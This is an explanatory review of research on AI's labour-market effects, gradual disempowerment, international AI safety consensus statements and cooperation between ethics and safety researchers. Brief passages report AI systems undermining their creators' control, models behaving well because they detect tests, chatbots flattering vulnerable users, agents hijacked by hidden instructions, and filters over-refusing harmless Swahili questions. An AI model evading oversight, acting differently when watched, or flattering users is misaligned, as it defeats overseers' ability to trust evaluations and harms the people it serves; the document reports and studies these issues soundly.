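The most closely watched evidence for displacement comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. It divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks language models could help with or take over. It found no sign of widespread job losses. From ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and 4% in the most exposed group.

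Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of jobs and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in exposed jobs was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in less exposed jobs (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81), up from a 15% gap a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people for exposed jobs but did not dismiss more. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly have Claude do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

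Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, which some critics blame, hardly changes the result. Adjusting for education has a much larger effect. Young people's employment grew by 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but this difference fell to 9.1 points once the team adjusted for the share of college graduates in each occupation. In a second sample, the same adjustment reduced the difference from 19.3 points to a statistically insignificant 5.9.

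This could mean that something other than AI has hurt young graduates, or that AI hurts them because it is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. In the second case, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate. Caution is also warranted because exposed and less exposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic, and the recent gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data.

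### Almost no effect in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces to find out which workers and employers used AI. The survey covered eleven occupations exposed to AI, including accounting, journalism and software development. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared users with non-users since chatbots arrived. By December 2024 the difference in earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data ruled out average effects larger than 2%.

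Users' work had changed more than their pay. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as reviewing AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% elsewhere. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other parts of their job. The new tasks are an effect the task model predicts, and they appeared before any effect on pay.

Young people's employment in exposed occupations fell in Denmark too, but no faster at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is the best evidence against the simple explanation that firms are replacing junior staff with chatbots. AI could still have played a role in ways that a comparison of users with non-users would miss. A firm might stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, or it might lose customers to a competitor that uses AI. The Danish records also end in 2024, so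 they provide little evidence about the effects of the far more capable AI agents of 2026.

Other research from 2026 is similarly mixed. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, Tucker found matching patterns by age and industry in US government records, and Hyman and colleagues found tentative signs of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California. Humlum and Vestergaard cite work by Yotzov and colleagues in which firms reported using AI widely but seeing little effect on employment. AI may well have reduced the hiring of some young Americans, but how much of the 19% gap it explains is unknown.

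### American jobs at the end of 2026

The national figures do not show a crisis caused by AI. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). But unemployment was 4.0%, and employment barely changed in any major industry (Newsroom America, *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%*, 2026). CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) links the slowdown to interest rates and inflation. Hourly pay rose by 3.0% over twelve months (Money Tracker Daily, *Jobs Report*, 2026), while prices rose by 3.8% in the year to October. Real wages were therefore probably falling, but inflation is enough to explain the fall.

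Companies increasingly mention AI when they announce layoffs. Blumenfeld (2026), in *Challenger Report*, counts 75,321 planned job cuts in November, 71% more than in October. Employers attributed 28% of them to AI. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) notes that these employers now include insurers and makers of consumer products as well as technology companies. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, according to the Chinese financial site CFi.CN (2026). That is fewer than one for every 1,000 employed Americans. Total announced cuts were 41% lower than in the same months of 2025, and hiring plans were up 36%.

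These counts depend on what companies choose to say. Executives may blame automation for cuts caused by falling sales, or may avoid mentioning AI for fear of bad publicity. Layoff figures also miss jobs that employers never fill, which is where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the gap.

Humlum and Vestergaard contrast two very different forecasts of AI's economic effects from 2025. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. Acemoglu expected AI to add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. Unemployment of 4.0% fits Acemoglu's view better so far, but Amodei's forecast runs to 2030.

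### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most general version of the second claim. It starts from two reasons why economies and governments serve people. People partly control these institutions deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the institutions also depend on people. Shops stock what people want because people have wages to spend, and governments build schools partly because they need skilled workers to tax. About 60% of American GDP goes to labour. Nobody has seen a modern economy without this dependence, so it is easy to underestimate how much it matters.

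Competition could take away people's bargaining power. A company that insists on human decisions may lose customers to one that lets AI decide faster and better, and a country that holds back may fall behind its rivals. As wages shrink relative to the economy, people would have less say over what companies produce. Governments would come to rely on taxes from AI profits, automated police would replace human officers, and AI would draft laws that few citizens can understand. Elections might continue, but a government would lose less by ignoring voters.

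Each loss makes the others harder to reverse. For example, companies enriched by automation could lobby against limits on it and pay for media that make it popular. In the milder outcome, people live comfortably but no longer decide anything important. In the worse one, people struggle to afford necessities because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. Kulveit and colleagues consider a permanent loss of human influence an existential catastrophe, and think it could end in extinction.

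No one has to plot any of this, unlike the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe, and it could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The argument is therefore hard to dismiss by pointing to better-behaved models. It is also hard to test, because Kulveit and colleagues describe mechanisms without measuring how strong they are. It would help to track the measures they suggest, which include AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make.

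### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine base a similar argument on incentives. They argue that companies and states look after ordinary people because people bring in profits or taxes, and because people can threaten those in power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first reason and weaken the second.

They expect companies to replace junior staff first and then work upward. In their example, an AI system does a junior employee's work for $10,000 a year, at least 80% less than the employee costs. The firm stops hiring juniors, then uses a recession as an excuse to lay off those it has. As the systems improve, it does the same to managers. Firms that refuse to replace staff lose business to competitors. The reduced hiring of young Americans resembles the start of this process, but it would also occur if AI never got beyond junior work.

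Workers could lose bargaining power well before they lose their jobs. If AI can do an employee's work for $10,000 a year, her employer has little reason to pay her much more than that, even if he would rather keep her. A strike would not help much, since the employer could keep operating without the strikers.

Today, an investor with a billion dollars still has to find and recruit talented people, and some of them become rich or powerful as a result. If money could buy any number of copies of an AI system better than the best engineer, investors would no longer need these people. Drago and Laine fear that whoever owned capital when this happened would have a permanent advantage. States would also have little financial reason to pay for schools or welfare, because educated citizens would no longer bring in revenue.

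### What oil states show

The name "intelligence curse" refers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in natural resources to have slow growth and widespread poverty. A ruler whose revenue comes from oil needs pipelines and a port, but not an educated population. Drago and Laine think AI revenue would have the same effect on governments.

Their own examples show that such an outcome is far from certain. They quote the political scientists Eibl and Hertog, who compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea. The two countries had similar resource income, slightly more than $8,000 per person, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to the threats that rulers see to their own survival. Norway,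 which was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, did better still, and its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen.

A state's sources of revenue are not much use as a warning sign that the intelligence curse is taking hold, although Drago and Laine suggest them as one. Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo gets about a third from mining, so the measure cannot distinguish the two. The institutions a country has when the money arrives seem to matter more. Drago and Laine cite a study by Masi and Ricciuti which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic avoided the decline.

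In other ways the comparison with oil understates the danger. Even Equatorial Guinea's president, with his oil revenue, needs soldiers to police demonstrations, and they might turn on him. If rulers spend on welfare because they fear revolt, automated police would remove that motive too. Oil states also have a reason to develop other industries because oil runs out, whereas AI keeps improving. Most countries have no leading AI company to tax. If foreign AI systems replaced their workers, these countries would lose tax revenue from wages without gaining an oil state's income.

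### Objections to the second claim

Pensioners are a good counterexample to the idea that political influence depends on work. They produce little and cannot strike, but democratic governments spend heavily on them because they vote. Drago and Laine could reply that pensioners live among workers who expect to grow old themselves, and that people still count the votes and enforce the laws. This reply is somewhat persuasive, but it implies that the danger comes from automating the police, the army and the civil service rather than from unemployment. A country could lose most of its jobs and remain a democracy if officials still had to obey election results.

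Ownership could also replace wages as a source of income and influence. If everyone held shares in AI companies, people could live on dividends and vote at shareholders' meetings. As a warning, Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which began the Industrial Revolution rich but lost power to entrepreneurs. They also cite work by Korinek and Stiglitz on whether people who contribute nothing to an economy could defend their property. Property law protects owners only if someone enforces it, so this objection also depends on who controls the courts and police.

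Some people expect demand for human work to survive because, for instance, parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine reply that parents may want them, but nobody will have an incentive to fund the schools. This assumes that parents have already lost their income and political influence, which is what the argument is supposed to show. With dividends or a basic income, parents could pay teachers themselves, and the teachers would spend their wages on other people's work.

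*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) questions another assumption, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people lose their place in society. Mass unemployment might well interrupt that progress. Companies could lose the customers whose spending pays for new data centres, and angry voters could demand limits while they still had the power to impose them. But an interruption in one country would have less effect if competing countries carried on.

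### One concern, several remedies

Economists and ethics researchers were studying work long before alignment researchers were. In 2018, Korinek and Stiglitz wrote about AI that replaces workers, and Gebru and colleagues later listed worker exploitation among the harms that the pause letter had ignored. The loss of workers' bargaining power gave alignment researchers their own reason to care. Kulveit and colleagues define alignment as how well a system satisfies what people want, and they apply the term to economies and governments as well as to AI models. On this definition, an economy that no longer needs workers may become misaligned even if all its machines follow instructions.

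The communities still focus on different periods. Ethics researchers study how an app treats a delivery driver now, labour economists ask what has happened to hiring since 2022, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about an irreversible loss. Saeri and colleagues' panel rated inequality and unemployment only for the years to 2030. The choice of period affects which remedies seem adequate.

Retraining makes sense if AI keeps creating tasks for people. Humlum and Vestergaard found that earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for chatbot users who changed occupation than for other employed workers, though those who switched may have been unusually able or ambitious. Retraining is less promising if employers stop hiring beginners, because experienced workers learned much of what they know in junior jobs. It would be useless if AI could also do every new task.

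Taxes and transfers would replace lost income no matter how capable AI became. Drago and Laine doubt that governments could afford a universal basic income before robots make the economy grow much faster, and fear that a country that taxed AI heavily would fall behind others. Kulveit and colleagues recommend taxing AI revenue but warn that redistribution shifts the problem from the economy to the state. A citizen whose entire income comes from the government has less leverage over it than one whose taxes fund it. An economist who wants to prevent poverty may consider a basic income a success, while an alignment researcher still worries that the government could stop paying it.

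Shared ownership would address this better if a government could not easily confiscate the shares. The holdings would also have to be enormous. If Norway's sovereign wealth fund earned 3% a year after inflation, its $300,000 per person would pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, far less than a salary. Few countries could build a fund even that large without the extraordinary profits AI is supposed to bring, and most of those profits may go to a few companies in a few countries.

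Limiting how fast AI is deployed would give people time to find other work and governments time to adapt. It would also delay AI's benefits, and companies would have a strong incentive to evade the limits. Kulveit and colleagues consider such limits mostly a stopgap for this reason, and think they would need international coordination.

Drago and Laine would rather change what developers build, so that AI makes people more productive instead of replacing them. This is close to Acemoglu's proposal to redirect AI research through public policy. The American payroll data partly support this idea, since young people's employment fell mainly where AI did tasks for its users. But a tool that helps a lawyer draft contracts today may draft them alone after the next update, and the employer, not the developer, decides whether to keep the lawyer.

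## Research priorities agreed at international gatherings of scientists

People who disagree about taxes or unemployment may still agree on the need to research whether AI agents reliably follow instructions. Since 2023, scientists from China, the West and elsewhere have met at least once a year to write down the research and safeguards they consider most urgent. Many are famous, but a name on such a document can indicate anything from agreement with the whole text to attendance at a two-day conference.

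### How a consensus statement is written

The clearest example is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), which came out of a conference on AI safety that Singapore's government organised on 26 April 2025. More than 100 researchers, company employees and officials from 11 countries attended. A committee of eight scientists compiled a draft from the 2025 International AI Safety Report and thirteen other research agendas and frameworks, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the British AI safety institute. The committee sent the draft to all the participants, collected comments in writing and in person, and revised it several times. The final version is dated 8 May.

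The first draft probably shapes such a document more than any later comment. Participants can ask for changes to a sentence, but anyone who thinks the committee chose the wrong subjects would have to persuade a hundred people to start again.

The document lists participants as contributors who speak only for themselves, so listing an employee does not commit OpenAI or Google DeepMind to anything. Song and colleagues say it brings together points of "broad consensus", but their account of the process mentions no vote, so outsiders cannot tell how many contributors support a particular priority.

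The second conference took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) describes a similar procedure. The committee grew to fourteen people, including all eight from 2025. One of the new members, Chris Meserole, came from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies. Four of the seven people in the secretariat came from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, two from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, and one from the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

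In April 2026, more than 100 experts discussed AI in nuclear and biological security at Asilomar in California. *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) states that the conference's secretariat, not the experts collectively, adopted the principles on the basis of these discussions.

At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, participants sign a joint statement. Signing is better evidence of agreement than being listed as a contributor, because signatories accept a particular text. It creates no legal duty and commits no funding, although AGORA, a database of AI governance documents, classes one of these statements as "enacted" in its entry *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good (IDAIS)* (2024).

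### Five dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists

Four computer scientists started the dialogues: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. According to the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the Safe AI Forum supports the series and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories. Company employees can still take part. The head of the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed one statement, and a researcher at Anthropic signed another.

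The first dialogue took place near Oxford on 31 October 2023, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The participants agreed that preventing unacceptable risks from advanced AI requires coordinated research and governance around the world. The agreement committed them to very little, but it gave Chinese and Western scientists a common text to build on.

In Beijing in March 2024, the scientists proposed red lines that developers should never let AI systems cross. They wanted to prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves without human involvement, seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. Some of these red lines are much easier to check than others. An inspector can test whether a model can copy itself to another computer, but would have to define "seeking power" before testing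 for it.

The Venice dialogue of September 2024 was about enforcement, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*. The signatories proposed international agreements and institutions for AI emergencies, and frameworks requiring developers to give assurances that their systems are safe. They also asked for more research on verification, so that states could check each other's claims about their AI systems.

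Scientists at a meeting hosted by the Berggruen Institute called AI safety a "global public good". To economists, a public good benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, as the eradication of smallpox did. This is also an obstacle, because each country has a reason to let others pay. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* called the scientists' agreement the most substantive consensus so far, but Noema is the institute's own magazine.

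At the Shanghai dialogue in July 2025, the signatories cited experimental evidence that some existing AI systems could undermine their creators' attempts to control them, and tended to do so. This was one of the forbidden behaviours. The signatories asked for mandatory safety evaluations and red lines that an international body could help verify. They also wanted research on systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards.

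The London dialogue of April 2026 focused on people who misuse AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the participants drafted and signed the statement within three days. They predicted that groups or individuals with minimal resources would gain some of states' cyberattack capabilities within a year. Readers can check this forecast in April 2027, although the phrase "certain state-level" capabilities is open to interpretation.

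The London proposals are the most specific of the five. The signatories want a legal compact, in addition to voluntary promises, under which dangerous cyber capabilities would trigger testing and a delayed release. They also want developers to give trusted defenders early access to new models, and governments to require screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the statement in English and in an official Chinese translation. The stakes are "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" in the English version, but hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives in the Chinese. The discrepancy is probably a translation error, and none of the proposals depends on these figures.

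### The report behind the research agendas

Much of the evidence in the Singapore agendas comes from the International AI Safety Report, which governments requested at the Bletchley summit. The second edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), appeared in February 2026. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including China, the European Union, India and Saudi Arabia, nominated members of an advisory panel. The panel commented on drafts, but the writers made the final decisions on content.

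In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues note that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go undetected. The 2026 Consensus cites this finding and adds that the testing organisation Apollo Research could not treat a Claude model's good behaviour as reliable evidence, because the model so often remarked that it was probably being tested. The Consensus therefore calls for tests with fewer cues that reveal they are tests.

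The safety report makes no policy recommendations. Its writers present this as part of their independence, since their task is to summarise evidence for policymakers. It probably has a political advantage too, because governments that regulate AI in very different ways can all nominate experts to review the evidence, but would find it much harder to approve a common policy. IISD's headline, *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, is misleading on this point, although the report does describe ways to manage risks.

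Policymakers cannot simply wait for better evidence, because the harm may happen before they have proof. But if they act early, they may lock in measures that do not work. A research agenda can ease this dilemma by directing money to the most important gaps in the evidence.

When the dialogues, the safety report and the Singapore agendas agree, it is partly because the same people worked on them. All four founders of the dialogues served on the 2026 Singapore committee. Bengio also chaired the safety report, and the other three were among its senior advisers.

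### From three pillars to four in Singapore

The 2025 Consensus divided research into three areas: risk assessment, development and control. One method of risk assessment is an uplift study, which compares people who have access to an AI model with people who do not. For example, if 6 of 50 novices can plan a laboratory procedure with only the internet and 15 of 50 can do it with a model's help, the success rate rises from 12% to 30%, an uplift of 18 percentage points.

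Development covers how engineers specify what a system should do, build it, and verify that it meets the specification. They also have to check that they specified the right thing. For example, a chatbot trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter them, which would meet the specification but make the chatbot a bad product.

Control means monitoring a system once it exists and intervening when it does not behave as intended.

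In 2026 the committee added a fourth pillar, societal resilience, which is society's ability to absorb failures and misuse that prevention doesn't stop. It includes faster repair of software flaws, screening of DNA orders and shared incident reports. The change is partly a rearrangement, because resilience and the monitoring of AI across society were already subsections of the control pillar in 2025. But making resilience its own pillar also reflects less confidence in prevention. In the 2026 Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, and that new models have raised the number of flaws found in some critical software by more than 1,000%.

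Resilience is a promising subject for cooperation because people can support it without agreeing on what will go wrong. Fallback systems, for example, help against both faults and attacks. Resilience offers less protection against harms that don't disrupt a system, such as a benefits program rejecting disabled applicants.

The organisers also looked for research that competitors can share without losing much. Boeing and Airbus compete for customers but exchange safety information, since a crash frightens passengers away from both. AI companies could similarly share filters that remove weapons instructions from training data. This approach makes agreement easier, but it favours subjects on which the participants' interests do not conflict. It is less suited to studying whether a company has too much market power, because that company could lose a great deal from the study.

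### Child safety, mental health and AI agents

The 2026 Consensus has a guide for policymakers that sorts the research into seven policy areas. Four are familiar from the London statement and earlier safety research: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, open-weight models and loss of control. The other three are child safety, mental health and AI agents in the economy.

On child safety, Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse increased by more than 26,000% between 2024 and 2025. This implies a small starting number, but they also cite a survey in which 1.2 million children in 11 countries reported that someone had turned their pictures into sexual images. They consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is that companies have not adopted common standards and safeguards that users cannot easily remove.

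Research on mental health is less advanced. Chatbots have reinforced the harmful beliefs of vulnerable users, and some of these cases ended in suicide. The priorities include finding ways to stop models from flattering users and running trials that begin with a few people, as trials of new medicines do. Researchers may also be able to spot problems earlier. In one study the Consensus cites, posts about emotional dependence on ChatGPT rose sharply on Reddit nearly six months before major news outlets reported the problem.

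The priorities under "AI agents in the economy" concern reliability and security rather than wages and jobs. They include confining agents to closed environments where mistakes do little damage, and protecting them from hidden instructions that would let a criminal take them over. Bengio and colleagues argue that doubts about reliability and security are holding back adoption. A labour economist might respond that adoption could put people out of work.

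A companion report on agents sets out ten principles. Here they are applied to an invented AI agent that orders medicines for a hospital:

| Stage | Principle | What it could mean for the hospital's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Design and development | Least privilege | It can order medicines but cannot open patients' records |
| Design and development | Traceable identity | Each order shows which agent placed it, and for whom |
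| Design and development | Auditability | Investigators can reconstruct what it did |
| Testing and deployment | Validated deployment | Staff test it under hospital conditions before it spends money |
| Testing and deployment | Adversarial resilience | A hidden instruction in a supplier's email does not change its orders |
| Testing and deployment | Multi-agent stability | It does not get into a bidding war with other hospitals' agents |
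| Operation and monitoring | Runtime assurance | Software checks its orders against safe limits while it works |
| Operation and monitoring | Interruptibility | A pharmacist can stop it at once |
| Operation and monitoring | Legibility | Staff can understand what it is doing and why |
| Operation and monitoring | Human oversight | A pharmacist approves unusual orders |

Some of these principles are easier to follow than others. Restricting an agent's access is ordinary computer security, but researchers still know little about keeping large groups of agents stable. Bengio and colleagues also point out that developers, cloud companies and the organisations that use agents share responsibility for them, and that none can make agents safe alone. The principles would help a hospital run its agent safely, but not decide whether to replace its purchasing staff with one.

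### Ethicists, economists and the missing subjects

Researchers from all the main communities contributed to the International AI Safety Report 2026. The economist Daron Acemoglu and the sociologist Alondra Nelson were senior advisers, and the economists David Autor and Anton Korinek informally reviewed material. The writers included Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who worked with Gyevnár to compare the ethics and safety literatures, and Sam Manning, who studied which American workers would find it hardest to adapt. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, also contributed, as did Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. Nobody who wrote "Stochastic Parrots" is listed as a contributor.

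The report covers less than this list suggests. The 2026 edition has sections on the labour market and human autonomy, but it drops the 2025 edition's coverage of bias, privacy, environmental damage and copyright. Bengio and colleagues say they now concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, and that other assessments, such as one by a new United Nations scientific panel, can deal with the rest. Concentrated power has no section of its own, although the Indian technology minister names it in a foreword among the subjects the report reviews.

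This division of labour is reasonable, since a report on every harm of AI would be either superficial or too long to read. But the Singapore agendas draw on the safety report, and unless they also draw on the UN panel's work, the people who set research priorities may never see the evidence about bias.

The Singapore conferences had a narrower range of contributors, most of them computer scientists, company employees, officials and staff of safety organisations. Exceptions included Xue Lan, a public policy scholar who served on both committees, and Rumman Chowdhury, known for research on algorithmic bias, who contributed in both years. In 2026 they also included Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab and two members of the Partnership on AI, which works on AI's social effects. Neither year's list includes Acemoglu, Korinek, Brynjolfsson or any other prominent AI economist. The dialogues'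 signatories are also mostly computer scientists, though they include the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the Chinese ethics researcher Zeng Yi.

The 2026 Consensus calls for field tests of AI's effects on labour, inequality and market concentration, and says that current research greatly neglects such effects on society. It cites *Gradual Disempowerment* as describing one way people could lose control. It also warns against "pluralism washing", in which technical efforts to make AI reflect many viewpoints distract from bias and unequal power. For example, a company might advertise that its chatbot respects every culture while a few executives decide what it may say. The Consensus cites ethics researchers, including Abeba Birhane, in support of this warning.

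However, none of these subjects became one of the seven policy areas, and the agenda excludes all research on AI policy. It also excludes narrow systems such as self-driving cars, which probably rules out many of the hiring and benefits programs that ethics researchers study. A researcher could therefore use the agenda to justify measuring how concentrated the AI market is, but not studying whether competition law would help.

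The second edition narrowed the gap between safety and ethics in one respect, by giving much more prominence to harms that people already suffer. Abusive images and dangerous chatbot conversations are now among the headline priorities. These harms come from misuse or malfunctioning products, but ethics researchers also study harm from systems that work as their owners intend, such as software that sets too fast a pace for warehouse staff, and economists study job losses that follow from AI's success. The gap is still wide on those subjects and on concentrated power.

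### Influence on governments and funding

The dialogues have given scientists access to powerful people. After the Beijing meeting, they presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who responded enthusiastically, according to the organisers. Participants in the Shanghai dialogue also met officials and technology executives, and Concordia AI's *Special Edition* reports that Geoffrey Hinton discussed AI safety privately with government officials.

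Chinese leaders now use similar language. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against the race to superintelligence, quotes a 2026 speech by Xi Jinping. Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for early warning and emergency response systems, which resemble the Venice proposals. But MIRI traces China's willingness to discuss AI governance to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. The scientists may have influenced the officials, or they may have proposed what the officials would already accept. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, was among the signatories.

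The evidence from companies is just as ambiguous. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of their most capable models in 2025, according to the safety report, and a few jurisdictions are turning some of these practices into law. These steps fit the Venice call for safety assurance, but many developers had already promised such plans at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, four months before the Venice dialogue.

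In February 2026, Singapore's minister Josephine Teo named an update of the Consensus and better testing tools as priorities for the coming year, as Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records. The update appeared in July. The United States, by contrast, supported the first International AI Safety Report but declined to sign the second after commenting on drafts, according to remarks by Bengio quoted in the newsletter *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). Bengio called the refusal largely symbolic.

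Governments in general seem to have different priorities from the scientists. Before a United Nations meeting on AI governance in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments put capacity-building first, meaning the development of the skills, computers and institutions a country needs to use AI, while most other groups put safety first.

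None of this links a particular budget or law to any of the statements. Song and colleagues called for faster investment in safety research in 2025, and a year later Bengio and colleagues wrote that spending on AI's capabilities was still outpacing safety efforts. Nobody has shown whether spending on safety would have been even lower without the first Consensus. More research money would not be enough. Bengio and colleagues think developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods, and that they need stronger incentives to use them.

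## Proposals for joint research across the four communities

Computer scientists wrote most of the Singapore agendas, which give little space to bias, wages and market power. Other researchers have proposed ways for the fields to work together more directly, through shared problems, shared tests, mixed teams or a common conference. They have tried only some of these ideas, mostly on a small scale.

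### Four ways to handle the divide

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which ethics and safety researchers handle disagreement. In radical confrontation, people mainly try to discredit the other side. This can expose hidden assumptions, such as whose evidence counts, but it drives away newcomers and people with mixed views. In disengagement, people refuse to discuss the dispute and tell everyone to get on with the technical work. This avoids conflict but leaves caricatures uncorrected, such as the belief that every safety researcher is a longtermist. In compartmentalised coexistence, the fields share conferences and committees but divide up the work, with one taking fairness and the other alignment. In critical bridging, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour, people state openly where they disagree and cooperate where they can.

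Fields that divide up topics and work separately can easily seem to be cooperating. The 2026 International AI Safety Report is arguably an example of this division, since it leaves bias and privacy to other assessments. A problem that involves both safety and fairness may then get attention from neither field. Suppose a company trains a chatbot to refuse questions about explosives, and it also starts to refuse farmers who ask about fertiliser in Swahili. A safety team that counts only dangerous answers would miss this, and so would a fairness team that studies only hiring programs.

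"Bridging" can mean connecting communities, reconciling worldviews or sharing problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue for sharing problems, and expect new communities to form around the joint work. Sharing a problem requires less agreement than reconciling worldviews. A longtermist and a critic of longtermism could fix a faulty chatbot together without agreeing on how much people in the far future matter.

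The choice was also practical, because studying communities and worldviews would have required sociological and anthropological research beyond the paper's scope. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh therefore did not compare the three approaches. They mention joint doctoral programmes and shared standards for peer review among the open questions, and either might do more. Their map of the literature shows that the fields already study some of the same problems, but not that working together would lead to more progress.

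Sharing a problem does not help much when researchers want incompatible solutions. For example, a safety researcher might want a company to scan every conversation for signs of a planned attack, while an ethics researcher might object to the surveillance. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a taxonomy of disagreements to identify where negotiation has to replace research. They also concede that confrontation may be useful where compromise would let a company look ethical without changing anything.

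One of their open questions is whether researchers could treat today's bias and a future loss of control as points on a single continuum, along which people lose power and agency. Such a framework might help the fields understand each other, but it would not determine which end of the continuum should be funded next.

### One test for misuse and unequal treatment

Safety researchers usually test a model by trying to make it misbehave, while ethics researchers audit it for bias. Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks, such as one that requires a model to both resist jailbreaks and treat groups fairly. They do not build one, but a simple made-up example shows how it could work and what could go wrong.

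Suppose testers give a chatbot 1,000 dangerous requests and 1,000 harmless questions about farming, half of them in English and half in Swahili. The misuse score *M* is the percentage of dangerous requests that the chatbot refuses. The equality score *E* is 100 minus the gap, in percentage points, between its refusal rates for harmless questions in the two languages. The overall score is the average:

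*S* = (*M* + *E*) / 2

| Chatbot | Dangerous requests refused | Harmless English questions refused | Harmless Swahili questions refused | *M* | *E* | *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 96% | 2% | 22% | 96 | 80 | 88 |
| Lenient | 80% | 2% | 6% | 80 | 96 | 88 |
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The strict and lenient chatbots both score 88, so a buyer who sees only the overall score would think them equally good. But the strict one refuses more than a fifth of the harmless Swahili questions, and the lenient one complies with a fifth of the dangerous requests. This trade-off could arise if both used a filter that was trained mostly on English and flags unfamiliar wording. Loosening the filter would let through more questions about both fertiliser and bombs.

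A chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score, so the test also needs to measure usefulness. The strict chatbot beats the lenient one if the misuse score counts for more than half of the total, and loses if it counts for less. Averaging the scores therefore doesn't settle the dispute about priorities, because the communities would still have to agree on the weights.

Roytburg and Miller write of "satisfying group fairness constraints", which suggests a pass mark for each score instead of an average. If the pass mark were 90, the strict and lenient chatbots would both fail. The developer would have a reason to improve the filter, perhaps by training it on more Swahili, instead of trading one harm for the other. Ethics and safety researchers would still have to agree on the pass marks, but they could see both results.

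### Mixed teams and borrowed methods

Roytburg and Miller also want conference tracks, workshops and doctoral meetings that require technical researchers and social scientists to write papers together, with reviewers from both groups. They hope this would reduce the professional disadvantage of working outside one's own field, since their network data show that researchers mostly write with colleagues from the same field.

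A team of engineers could easily satisfy such a rule by adding a sociologist who contributed very little. The rule would also automatically increase co-authorship between fields, making co-authorship a weaker measure of whether they really cooperate. And it would exclude some useful work, such as Roytburg and Miller's paper on the divide, because they belong to departments of machine learning and computer science.

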